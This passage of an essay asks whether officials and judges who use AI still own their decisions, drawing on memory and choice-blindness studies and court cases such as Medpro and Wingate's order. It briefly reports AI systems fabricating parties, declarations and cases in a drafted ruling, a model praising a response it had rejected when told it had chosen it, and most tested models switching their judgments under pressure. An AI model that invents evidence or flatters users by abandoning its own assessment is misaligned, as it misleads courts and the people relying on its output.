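When people had written their own sentence about an AI idea, they credited the idea to themselves about six times out of ten. Guessing would have been more accurate, since it would have been wrong only about half the time. People were no more confident when they were right about where such an idea came from than when they were wrong. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100, only slightly below the 85 they reported when both the idea and the sentence were their own.

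An officer who takes her grounds from the page and rewrites them in her own words works in much the same way. Weeks later, she will recognise the wording of the refusal letter as hers, and may sincerely misremember the grounds as hers too. Requiring officers to write their own letters could therefore make it harder for them to remember what the AI contributed.

The experiment was a hard test of memory. Participants each produced 40 ideas of a few words, had little reason to care about them, and did not see the original keywords again. The officer makes fewer decisions in a day, and they matter more, but she makes them week after week and many of the files are similar.

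Zindulka and colleagues connect their results to earlier research on how people work out where a memory came from. When people cannot recall producing something, they rely on clues such as how familiar it feels and how easily it comes to mind. They can take ease of reading as a sign that they wrote a text themselves, so they may be especially likely to mistake fluent AI text for their own. The experiment did not test this explanation.

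People are more aware of the AI's contribution just after they finish. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave computer science students three programming tasks and analysed results from 55 students. Some could use ChatGPT-4.5, and the rest could use Google with its AI features turned off. Immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group said that on average 45% of their submitted code was their own, compared with 81% in the Google group, so the students with ChatGPT evidently knew they had had help. The study did not compare these estimates with how much of the code the students had actually written, so it cannot show how accurate the estimates were.

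The students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the tasks, compared with 69% for the others, but remembered less about them. On a ten-question quiz about the tasks and their own solutions, they scored 41% straight afterwards and the others scored 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. The gap hardly changed, which suggests that the students with ChatGPT had taken in less at the start rather than forgotten it faster. This may be partly because they spent less time on the tasks, about 16 minutes instead of 24.

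In one question, Bergh and Vassar asked the students to recall a line of code they had submitted. Immediately after the tasks, 48% of those with ChatGPT recalled one accurately, compared with 85% of the others. Two days later, 41% of those with ChatGPT could not recall any part of a line, compared with 4% of the others. They did not run statistical tests on this question alone. They also mention an earlier study where beginners learning Python with AI help remembered about as much as those without it, so the effect may depend on how people use the tool.

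In an older and more famous experiment, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues recorded people's brain activity as they wrote essays with or without a language model. Bergh and Vassar report that people who used the model struggled to recall or quote what they had written and felt the least ownership of it. Their difficulty sounds much like that of an officer who cannot say what is in her own refusal letter.

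The evidence is weak, however. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the sample was small for the number of comparisons, which makes it more likely that some of the apparent effects were due to chance. The critics also fault the analysis of brain activity and say that the paper gives too little detail for others to reproduce its results. In a later session, some people who had used the model wrote without it, and some who had written unaided began to use it. According to the critics, the paper's results section reports that the first group did better on the quoting test, but its discussion section reports the opposite. The study of programming students is also small, but its recall test is better evidence because three people marked each answer without knowing who had used AI.

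### What planted errors can show about accurate systems

The AI systems in these experiments were wrong far more often than the best systems of late 2026 would be on similar questions. Marcoccia and colleagues found that several newer models answered most of their film questions correctly. Experiments with planted errors can show how people respond when an AI is wrong, but not how often AI is wrong or whether people are better off with it overall.

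Shaw and Nave's first experiment illustrates the difference. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would get about 69% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% on their own. A chatbot would improve their results as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time.

People might behave differently with a system that is nearly always right, though. The participants had little reason to expect a chatbot to be wrong half the time, and those who got feedback became more careful. With such a system, feedback would mostly encourage people to stop checking. Its mistakes might also be different. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave wrong answers that people often reach by themselves, which makes them easy to accept. A better system might make subtler mistakes that are even harder to catch, or strange ones that anybody would notice. Marcoccia and colleagues say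 nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when AI advice is usually correct.

Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a statistically better system may be best. They worry that people "may not know when or why they have deferred". This matters for the housing officer even if the system is excellent, because she can't tell the applicant that she relied on it unless she knows that she did.

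More accurate systems will make this harder to detect. An experimenter can recognise surrender when the AI is wrong, because a person who had thought the problem through might have rejected its answer. When the AI is right, someone who reasoned carefully and someone who copied it give the same answer. If the housing system were right in 98 cases out of 100, an officer who accepted its answers without opening a file could have an almost perfect record.

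The findings about memory probably apply more directly to accurate systems, since they do not depend on the AI being wrong. People can misremember the source of an AI's good idea as easily as that of a bad one, and perhaps more easily, because nothing goes wrong later to remind them.

None of these experiments asked people, right after a decision, which reasons they had worked out themselves and then checked their answers against a log of what they had done. A council could try this with its own officers by asking them which documents were decisive and then checking whether they had opened those documents before signing.

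## Are people's explanations of their own decisions true?

The housing officer could be wrong about which documents decided the case, even if the council's computer log shows that she opened every document she names before she signed. Every view that she should explain her decision assumes that she can give a true explanation, and some psychologists have doubted this for about fifty years.

### Stockings and cords

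In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described a mock consumer survey in which they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually "with a worried glance at the interviewer".

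Nisbett and Wilson also cited a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He asked people to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart to reach both at once. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically solved the problem within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third later mentioned his hint, even when he pressed them. He had also shown some people a useless hint before the real one, and all of them said that the useless hint had helped and the real one had not. So even people who name the right influence may have chosen it only because it seemed plausible.

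These experiments can't show how often people are wrong in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong. They also reported that their own predictions of what would influence people were no more accurate than people's reports of what had influenced them.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical defence of introspection, argues that sceptics have misread the stocking experiment. On this view, position was a cause of the shoppers' thinking, but introspection should tell people about the thinking itself, not its causes. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, shows why this matters with two imagined shoppers. Sylvia chooses the right-hand pair because she believes it is the brightest. Roberto chooses it because of its position and only thinks of brightness when asked why. Both say "because it was the brightest", but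 only Roberto's answer is a rationalisation.

An officer who reads the AI's page and then the file could easily be in Sylvia's position. The officer refuses because she believes the man's condition is stable, and she truthfully says so. But she may have found the GP's letter reassuring only because she had already read on the AI's page that he was stable. Her explanation would then be accurate about her reason but leave out the AI's influence on it.

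### Explaining a choice one did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) tested individual explanations more directly. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People immediately noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps. The researchers called the failure to notice "choice blindness".

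People explained the swapped choices with as much detail, emotion and certainty as their real ones. Some praised a feature that only the rejected face had. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for example mentioning a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar experiment with AI text. Companies train AI models partly on people's choices between pairs of responses, and Wu wanted to test how reliable those choices are. Fifty people recruited online each made 20 such choices. After four of the choices, Wu showed them the response they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. They did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%).

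One participant compared two responses to the question of why people call Lucifer the "morning star", and chose the one that mentioned Venus, which shines in the morning sky and which people came to associate with the Devil. The screen then showed the other response, which wrongly stated that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised its "specific and accurate information" and repeated the claim about brightness.

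Most participants did not do this. Wu sorted the justifications for the 182 swaps by which response they fitted:

- 42 fitted the rejected response on the screen, as in the Lucifer example;
- 69 fitted the response that the person had originally chosen; and
- 71 were too vague to fit one more than the other, such as "Good response. I like it".

People clearly defended the response they had rejected in about a fifth of all swaps. More often, they gave reasons that matched their real choice, and those reasons may well have been true. The vague answers are a bigger concern for a council than they might seem, because a refusal letter that mentions only "careful consideration of all the evidence" would fit any decision and nobody could show it to be false.

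Wu's participants also had little reason to care which response was better. They agreed with the responses' original raters only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so many of their choices may have been close to arbitrary. They could not look at both responses again before justifying their choice. The housing officer, by contrast, can reopen the file, and a man's home depends on her decision.

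### Noticing a swap without mentioning it

People are more likely to notice a switch when they have opinions about the subject. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park how far they agreed with 12 moral statements. A hidden paper slip then reversed two of the statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should not monitor emails on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should. People noticed these reversals more often than swapped faces, but 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. People missed about a third of the reversals even when they had given the most extreme rating possible.

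Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice a swap and keep quiet. They had 64 people choose between pictures on a computer, swapped eight of each person's choices, and afterwards asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet.

| Experiment | Choice | Swaps reported at the time | Including swaps identified afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
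| Johansson and colleagues | Faces, in person | 13% | 26% at most |
| Hall and colleagues | Moral principles | 34% | 44% |
| Hall and colleagues | Current moral issues | 49% | 50% |
| Wu | AI responses | 9% | No comparable figure |
| Grassi and colleagues | Colour photographs, on a screen | 56% | 92% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Faces, on a screen | 60% | 72% |

Grassi and colleagues estimate that people noticed about two-thirds of the swaps they did not report. People's pupils also widened, a sign of surprise, after a swap whether or not they mentioned it. Some of those who said nothing thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others assumed the swaps were part of the experiment.

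The estimate depends heavily on the colour photographs, where people later identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported. With faces, they identified only 29%, and about a third of the pairs they picked out had not been swapped. Hall and colleagues had also tried to make it easy for people to correct an apparent slip, and thought participants were genuinely surprised afterwards. Silent noticing probably explains a good deal of choice blindness, but not all of it. Wu's results fit this, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who described them afterwards without having objected to any.

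This is reassuring about people's self-knowledge but not about their explanations. In the photograph experiment, ten people never objected to a swap, and eight of them said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. They knew what they had chosen but justified a different picture because the task seemed to require it. An officer whose manager asks her to write up a refusal might do the same.

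### What people can report accurately

The best evidence that people's explanations are true comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies with 1,144 people. In two of them, each participant made 100 choices between imaginary rental homes, described by nine features such as size and nearby traffic. Participants then rated how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these ratings with a statistical model of their choices.

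Participants' explanations closely matched their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in the other, where 1 would be a perfect match, and it was 0.57 in a third study, about films. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high when those people were excluded. Decision scientists had predicted a correlation of only 0.44 for the homes. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices, and were paid more for accurate answers, were worse than the participant at identifying what had mattered. So participants apparently knew something about their choices that an observer could not infer.

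Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate than others. Morris and colleagues had also listed the features in a table and told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing. An officer with a sixty-page file has no such table and has many other things to pay attention to. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* discusses whether people could train themselves to observe their own thinking.

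These results are compatible with the stocking experiment. People seem to be fairly good at reporting how heavily they weighed the considerations they had in mind, and poor at noticing influences they would never count as reasons. The officer can probably say whether the GP's letter mattered more to her than the sister's visits. She is less likely to know how she would have read the letter if the AI had recommended acceptance.

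### When anyone can produce a good explanation

Readers have always had to judge an explanation partly by its quality. A detailed, well-organised defence of a decision used to be some evidence of careful thought, because it was difficult to write without having thought about the case. It is much weaker evidence now that AI can write one.

Suppose half of a council's officers reason carefully. Without AI, careful officers write a convincing letter 90% of the time and careless ones 30% of the time. A reader who receives a convincing letter can be 75% confident that a careful officer wrote it. Now suppose AI raises these figures to 95% and 90%. The letters are more convincing on average, but the reader's confidence falls to about 51%, barely above the 50% they would have without reading the letter. These numbers are invented, but confidence will fall whenever AI helps careless officers much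 more than careful ones.

Wu found one case in 100 trials of an AI justifying a choice it had not made. DeepSeek-V3 preferred one of two responses and called the other "unhelpful and repetitive". When Wu told it that it had preferred the response it had rejected, it praised that response as focused and clear. But when Wu told 13 models, all now fairly old, that the response they had rejected was much better and asked them to reconsider, the median model switched in 91% of trials.

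An officer could get a well-sourced refusal letter from an AI by asking for the strongest grounds for refusal, without misleading or pressuring it. Since the file contains real evidence on both sides, she could have asked for the strongest grounds for acceptance instead and received an equally well-sourced letter.

A reviewing officer could question her in person, without the AI, about the evidence and similar cases. This would test her understanding of the grounds better than reading her letter would. But she might have learned the grounds from the AI that morning, so her answers would still not show why she signed the refusal two weeks earlier.

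### Explanations as reports and as commitments

If the officer tells the applicant, "I refused because your sister's help is consistent and predictable," she is reporting what led her to refuse him. She is also committing herself to the claim that this is a good reason to refuse him, and others can hold her to it.

Bortolotti makes a related distinction between explaining a choice and justifying it. A third imaginary shopper, Swati, also chooses the right-hand stockings because of their position. When someone asks why, she assumes they want a good reason rather than an account of what influenced her, and says that the pair is the brightest. Her answer is still a bad one, but anyone can see that by looking at the stockings.

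Others can test the officer's commitment in a similar way, without knowing what went on in her mind. If the sister's visits turn out to be irregular, the reason she gave fails and the council should look at the case again. If the officer later accepts an applicant with equally reliable support, her manager can ask what was different. Both tests work the same way whether the officer or the AI first suggested the reason. The evidence about choice blindness therefore weakens explanations as commitments much less than it weakens explanations as reports.

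Holding people to their commitments will not expose every false explanation, though. Bortolotti describes a company director who hires Tim instead of Arya and sincerely says that Tim had more relevant experience. Arya had just as much, so anyone who compares their CVs can reject the reason. But suppose Tim really had worked a year longer. The CVs would then support the reason even if the director had actually preferred Tim because he was a man. Someone would have to examine many of the director's decisions to discover the bias. Similarly, an officer who signs whatever the AI recommends might have a defensible ground for every refusal, and only her record across many cases would suggest that she was not deciding them herself.

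An officer who adopts good grounds for a decision after making it owns only the decision to stand by it, not the original decision. Defending the original decision may also change what she believes. Wu cites experiments in which people were tricked into thinking they had chosen certain faces and later came to prefer them. Grassi and colleagues suspect that such people had often knowingly changed their minds. Either way, a rationalisation could become a real reason in the officer's later cases, and she might then find it harder to remember that it played no part in the first one.

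### Why the date of a note matters

At first glance, *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people explain their choices accurately right after making them and less reliably later. The researchers asked 50 people to compare pairs of situations and choose the one in which they would rather have AI help with an email. People mainly wanted help when an email would take a lot of effort to write, and urgency had no measurable effect overall. Yet they mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave immediately after a choice and in 66% of their reflections at the end.

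The later answers mentioned more themes, however, averaging 2.8 each instead of about one. As a share of everything people mentioned, urgency rose only from about 20% to 24%, and it was already the most common reason given immediately after a choice. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers and the people choosing faces also explained themselves straight away, so writing a reason down promptly does not make it true.

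The stronger argument for writing a note on the day of the decision is that the officer does not yet know the outcome, so she cannot adjust her explanation to fit it. If the applicant ends up in hospital a month after the refusal, an officer who explains herself then may remember having had doubts, or may emphasise whatever made his relapse seem unforeseeable.

An early note also lets the council check a later account. Suppose the officer says she discounted the psychiatrist's report because of the GP's recent letter. If her note from the day she signed mentions the letter, the council has some reason to believe her. If the note only repeats the AI's page, her explanation may be a rationalisation, even if she is sincere. Without a note, the council has to rely on her memory, and people often forget which ideas came from an AI.

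The AI could also have written the note, so a date alone does not prove that the officer thought of the reasons herself. A note made before signing shows what she was prepared to stand by at the time. If she writes it before she sees any AI output on the case, it is also good evidence of how she judged the file herself, because the AI cannot have suggested what she wrote.

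## How courts decide whether a ruling was the judge's own

A council that doubts an officer's explanation can at least question her, but an appeal court does not normally question the judge whose ruling it is reviewing. The court has to work out from the ruling and the case record whether the judge thought the matter through. Appeal courts did this before AI, because judges sometimes copied their rulings from a party's written arguments.

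### Copying from the parties

*Crinion v IG Markets* began when a trading firm sued a father and son from Dublin over debts on their accounts. The trial judge asked both sides' barristers for written closing arguments, then edited the firm's argument into his judgment. According to *Do easy cases make bad law?* (2013), 94% of the judgment's words came from the firm's argument.

The Crinions went to the Court of Appeal in London in 2013. The Irish Times' *Dublin father and son lose London appeal over share dealing losses* reports that they challenged the copying, not the judge's conclusions about the debts. They argued that whether he had thought independently was "of its nature unknowable", so the court should go by the impression his judgment gave.

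The court agreed that appearances matter and called the copying "thoroughly bad practice". But it held that a judgment should stand if a careful reading shows that the judge evaluated the essential issues and did not "simply surrender his responsibility to counsel". The court decided, with some hesitation, that this judge had done enough, and the Crinions lost.

The Supreme Court of Canada decided a similar case, *Cojocaru*, at about the same time. Eric Cojocaru had suffered brain damage at birth, and he and his mother sued the hospital and its staff. After a 30-day trial, the judge awarded them $4 million. He had copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his reasons from the Cojocarus' submissions without saying so, according to York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013).

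A majority of the provincial appeal court ordered a new trial because it thought a reasonable observer could not be persuaded that the judge had examined the evidence independently. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Canadian law presumes that judges decide cases with integrity, so the defendants had to show that a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would conclude that the judge had not put his mind to the issues. Proof that he had copied, with or without attribution, was not enough. The University of Hong Kong notes in a summary of the case that the judge had rejected some of the family's submissions and reached some conclusions in his own words.

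The Supreme Court then considered whether the judge had been right. The court left only one defendant liable, as Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn't Wrong of Itself* (2013) explains. The other defendants could not prove that the judge had failed to think for himself, but the court found them not liable because his conclusions about them were wrong.

The most recent of the copying cases is the Upper Tribunal's *Medpro Healthcare Limited & Anor v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). HMRC, the UK tax authority, had imposed penalties of more than £1 million on a company and its director. They appealed months late, partly because the director had been ill and his adviser had overlooked a deadline. A judge of the First-tier Tribunal, where tax appeals begin, refused to let them appeal late.

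The judge's decision had 122 paragraphs, and almost all of the first 109 came from HMRC's and the taxpayers' written arguments, without acknowledgement. On each point, the decision set out only the winning side's argument. The judge had also deleted some footnotes, and as a result attributed a quotation to the wrong court.

The Upper Tribunal held that it must be clear from a "fair reading" of a decision that the judge exercised independent judgement. It tried to be generous, since the judge was experienced, had a heavy workload and had released the decision ten days after the hearing. But it could not tell how much weight, if any, he had given to the director's illness. It allowed the appeal because the reasons were inadequate, and added that it would have done so even without the copying. HMRC later appealed on a different point and did not challenge this part of the ruling, according to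 the Court of Appeal's judgment in *HMRC v Medpro* (2026).

The Upper Tribunal also refused to guess at the judge's missing reasoning. It said that inferring what he was thinking would have meant remaking the decision rather than working out his reasons for it. This holds even if the result was right, because the parties are entitled to a reasoned decision on the arguments they made.

A doubtful case would probably come out differently under the Canadian and English tests. In *Cojocaru*, the judge got the benefit of the doubt because the defendants had to displace a presumption. In *Medpro*, the tribunal asked whether it could be satisfied that the judge had done his job. It couldn't, so the taxpayers won.

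### A judge who said he had used AI

Three weeks after *Medpro*, another tax judge applied its test to his own decision. *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025) required Christopher McNall, in the First-tier Tribunal, to decide which documents HMRC must hand over to eleven taxpayers in a dispute worth about £15 million. At the end of his decision, he wrote that he had used AI for the first time, mainly to summarise the documents. He said he had treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and done no legal research with AI. He wrote that the weighing of the arguments and the terms of the order had been "entirely mine".

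McNall also said he thought the case was suitable for using AI because it raised a separate procedural question, both sides had argued in writing, and he did not have to decide whether anybody was telling the truth. A judge who had heard witnesses would have had evidence that no summary of the written arguments could contain. In *Medpro*, one of the Upper Tribunal's concerns was that the decision barely mentioned what the witnesses had said.

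The text of McNall's decision gives his claim some support. He took what he called a middle course between the two sides, allowing some requests, narrowing others and refusing one. He noticed that the taxpayers had eight documents that were not on HMRC's list, and he set out five possible explanations for why HMRC had apparently not mentioned certain letters. Someone who had only approved a summary would be less likely to include these details, though an AI could also have suggested them.

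His statement is still his own account, not a finding by another court. He listed the five sets of written arguments he had considered but did not say whether he read them before or after the summaries. If he read the summaries first, they may have influenced what he thought the dispute was about, even if every sentence in them was accurate.

### An order with invented evidence

In July 2025, US district judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools and universities. His order named parties who were not in the case, quoted words that were not in the law, and relied on declarations from people who did not exist or had never taken part. It also described effects that nobody had alleged on three state universities, according to the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations*.

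The state's lawyers asked about the errors two days later, and Judge Wingate replaced the order the next day. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025) points out that the replacement carried the original date and still cited a case that did not seem to exist, and that the original disappeared from the public docket. Wingate declined to explain further. In August he issued a longer-lasting injunction that incorporated the replacement order, including the non-existent case, which the press had already identified.

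Judge Wingate explained what had happened in October 2025, after a US senator asked about AI. Magnolia Tribune's *Judge Wingate admits mistake in use of AI in drafting order* (2025) quotes his letter, in which he said that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" and that his office had published an early draft by mistake. From then on, a second clerk would review every draft, and staff would print every cited case and attach it to the final version. Those checks would have caught the invented case, but they could not show whether thinking about the reasoning had led the judge to agree with it.

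When the appeal reached the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, Judge Jerry Smith asked whether anyone could be confident that the order's reliance on nonexistent people and statements had not affected the lower-court judge's reasoning (Legaltech Monitor, 2026). Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) summarises the lower-court judge's position: the errors were "clerical" and had not affected the core of his reasoning.

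In *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the Fifth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 22 October 2026 and sent the case to a different judge. Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026) and Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) reproduce long passages of the opinion. The court mainly objected that the legal analysis was bad and that the judge had deleted the false evidence without explaining why the order should survive without it. In the analysis, the judge accepted the plaintiffs' claims and barely considered the other side's arguments, much like the one-sidedness in *Medpro*.

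That second complaint is a useful test of whether someone owns a decision. If the invented facts had supported the order, the judge should have reconsidered it when he removed them. If they had not, he should have been able to explain what did support it and why he had mentioned them. He neither reconsidered the order nor gave that explanation. The same test applies to a housing officer who learns that the applicant's sister has moved abroad, deletes the sentence about her visits and reissues the refusal.

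The Fifth Circuit did not decide how much of the order was the judge's own work, because the usual test for moving a case to another judge did not require it to. It wrote only that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law. Under that test, a court considers whether the first judge would find it hard to put aside views based on mistaken findings, whether public respect for the courts would suffer if he kept the case, and how much work a new judge would have to repeat. The court thought that Wingate, after so much embarrassment, would be tempted to look for reasons to show that he had been right all along.

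Only two of the three judges backed the harshest passages. The third, Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which cancelled the ruling and reassigned the case. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026) noted that the plaintiffs could still ask for a rehearing.

Signs of AI in a ruling do not always invalidate it. In October 2026, a ruling in Cagliari, Italy, survived a challenge despite containing a fragment of chatbot text. This is consistent with *Crinion*, because the fragment shows that a chatbot supplied some of the words and nobody proofread them properly, but the judge may still have decided the case. In Johannesburg the same year, Judge Opperman considered what would follow if a machine had been the true decision-maker, but did not find that anyone had used AI. The remarks therefore leave open how a party would prove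 that a machine had made the decision.

### What the tests can detect

In the copying cases, the parties could prove the copying because they had written the original. The two sides in *Medpro* gave the Upper Tribunal an agreed copy of the decision with the borrowed passages marked. Even so, the taxpayers' barrister noticed the extent of the copying only shortly before the hearing, more than a year and a half after the decision. In *Crinion*, one of the appeal judges, Sir Stephen Sedley, said that computers had made this kind of copying very easy to do and embarrassingly easy to prove. AI has made it even easier to do, but the parties normally don't see the AI's draft, so the losing party has nothing to compare the ruling with.

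Invented citations are the main exception, since anyone can look them up. They are good evidence that nobody checked the text, but weaker evidence about who did the thinking. Suppose one judge reads the whole file, decides the case and asks an AI to write up her reasons, but misses a false citation in the AI's text. Another judge signs a flawless AI draft without reading the file. The first judge may have her ruling overturned and be named in the newspapers, while the second will probably face no consequences.

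Errors in rulings are often discovered by luck. On the day Wingate withdrew his order, a federal judge in New Jersey withdrew an opinion that misstated the results of earlier cases and contained fake quotations. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the errors surfaced when lawyers tried to cite the opinion in another case. At the time, the researcher Damien Charlotin's database of legal cases involving AI errors had nearly 250 entries, four of them judges' rulings. Judges may make fewer of these errors than lawyers, but the database can include only errors that somebody noticed, and lawyers' briefs have an opponent looking for mistakes. Dechert describes a more recent case in which an Oklahoma state judge told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and had written an order citing two cases that did not exist.

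Better AI will make invented citations a less useful clue to AI use. In June 2026, another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, disciplined two lawyers over their briefs and distinguished between two kinds of AI error. Its opinion, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ninth Circuit on AI Hallucinations* (2026), uses "fabrications" for cases or quotations that do not exist and "inaccuracies" for claims that the cited source does not support, such as presenting an argument that a court rejected as one it accepted. The Ninth Circuit observed that newer models fabricate less but still produce inaccuracies, which readers are more likely to miss and may not be able to distinguish from poor legal reasoning. If a judge's ruling contained such an error, an appeals court might correct it without suspecting AI.

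The other signs are also becoming less informative. In the copying cases, courts counted it in a judge's favour if the judge had dealt with the losing side's arguments, rejected some of the winner's points and written some conclusions in the judge's own words. An AI can now supply all of this on request. If the judge in *Medpro* had asked an AI to add a fair summary of the taxpayers' case and a paragraph weighing the director's illness, his decision would have been much harder to overturn, whether or not he had weighed the illness himself.

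The court in *Crinion*, one of the copying cases, feared that a judge who relies heavily on one party's text will fail to do justice to the other. That worry is weaker when the text comes from an AI, which is not a party and has no stake in the result. An AI can still produce a lopsided draft if the judge gives it one side's brief or asks for reasons to reach a particular result. And the parties don't get to read and answer an AI draft before the judge decides, as they can with each other's written arguments.

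Some lawyers might say it doesn't matter whether a ruling was the judge's own, because an appeal exists to correct mistakes, and sound reasons that answer both sides' arguments give the loser everything an appeal is meant to protect. The Upper Tribunal's explanation of why judges must give reasons partly supports this view. It said that the losing party needs to know why they lost and whether they have grounds for an appeal. Written reasons can serve both purposes whoever drafted them. This view also gives a practical answer to the Crinions' argument that nobody can know whether a judge thought independently, since courts can at least insist on reasons that stand up to examination.

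That is a good defence of the tests where the law has one right answer, because a higher court can check the answer. It is less convincing where the law leaves room for judgement, as it did in *Medpro*. Parliament had given the First-tier Tribunal a choice about whether to allow late appeals, and two conscientious judges might have chosen differently. An appeal court will usually accept either choice if the reasons are adequate. The loser's main protection is therefore that the judge really makes the choice, which the appeal court can't see. Deciding whether the homeless man is "vulnerable" also calls for this kind of judgement.

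### Whether judges should have to disclose AI use

Disclosure would give the parties something to investigate. If a judge says an AI summarised the evidence, the losing side can compare the ruling with the documents and look for what the summary left out. McNall's statement is a helpful model because he said which task he had used AI for, how he had treated the result and what he had not used AI for. The parties would learn very little from a bare statement that a judge had used AI, especially once most judges do.

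English judges do not generally have to describe their preparatory work, as McNall acknowledged and the judiciary's guidance on AI confirms. This makes some sense, because nobody expects a judge to list the textbooks she consulted or the paragraphs her clerk drafted. It would be odd to require more detail about an AI's spelling correction than about a clerk's first draft of the whole ruling. A duty to disclose could also lead to disputes about how the judge had worked, which the parties would have to pay for even if the ruling was sound.

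Judges who speak openly about using AI may also attract suspicion. In February 2026, a Fifth Circuit panel reviewing a Texas election case remarked on an interview in which the district judge had described using AI for some of his work on an election case. *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports that the panel was not sure it was the same case, but quoted a senator's warning that AI must not replace legal judgement. Other judges could reasonably decide that it is safer to say nothing. Voluntary disclosure would then come mostly from confident and careful judges like McNall, and the public would learn about careless use only after something went wrong, as with Wingate, whose explanation came three months after his order.

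Disclosing a ruling's sources does not fix what was wrong with it. Chong (2022) argues in *Justice Shortchanged?* that when a judgment largely reproduces one side's prose, the other side has cause for complaint whether or not the judge acknowledges the source. Likewise, a judge who admits to adopting an AI system's analysis without reading the file has made an honest disclosure, but the admission is also a good ground of appeal. A sincere disclosure could also be mistaken, since people are often wrong about what influenced them and which ideas came from an AI.

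Working notes that a judge made before she saw an AI draft would be better evidence than a statement made at the end. But courts have strong reasons not to demand them. In 1941, when the *Morgan* case returned to the US Supreme Court, the court said that the Secretary of Agriculture should never have had to testify about how he reached his decision, and compared him to a judge, who cannot be questioned in that way. Judges need to be able to try an idea and drop it without a losing party later quoting it against them. If they expected others to read their notes, they would probably write them for those readers, possibly with an AI's help.

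A more modest rule would require judges to keep the AI's output but let them keep their own notes private. Court staff could store the summaries and drafts, and an appeal court could request them if a party found a concrete reason for doubt, such as a citation to a nonexistent case. This would restore the comparison the parties could make in *Medpro*. Nobody would have a reason to request a flawless draft, so the courts would also have to examine a random sample. The comparison would show only how much text the judge had kept. As in *Crinion*, somebody would still have to decide whether she had kept it because she agreed with it.

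The objections are weaker for a housing officer, because she has no judicial independence to protect and her managers are already entitled to ask how she works. If the council keeps each AI page with the refusal letter that followed it, a reviewing officer can compare them. If the letter relies on the same documents as the page and leaves out the same psychiatrist's report, the reviewer would have good reason to ask her whether she had opened the file.

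## Does having to give reasons lead to better decisions?

A housing officer may read a file more carefully if she knows before she signs the decision that someone will ask for her reasons. Requiring reasons would then be useful even if nobody ever looked at them. A reviewing officer's questions come too late to change how she read the file.

### Who is asking, and when

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces people's biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. It concludes that people think harder and more self-critically mainly when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience. It also helps if people don't know the audience's views, and if the audience cares about accuracy and about how people reached their conclusions. In other conditions, people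 tend to defend what they have already decided or say what the audience wants to hear.

An earlier experiment shows how these reactions differ. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four controversial policies, including capital punishment. Some gave their views in confidence. Others expected to explain them to another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, as conservative or not at all. Some wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and others afterwards.

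The researchers scored these thoughts for complexity. A person who simply called capital punishment barbaric scored lower than one who thought some crimes deserved it but worried about executing someone innocent. As the researchers had predicted, people who knew the other participant's views moved towards that participant's views. People who did not know them thought in more complex ways, provided they had not yet taken a position. Those who had already taken one mostly came up with arguments for it.

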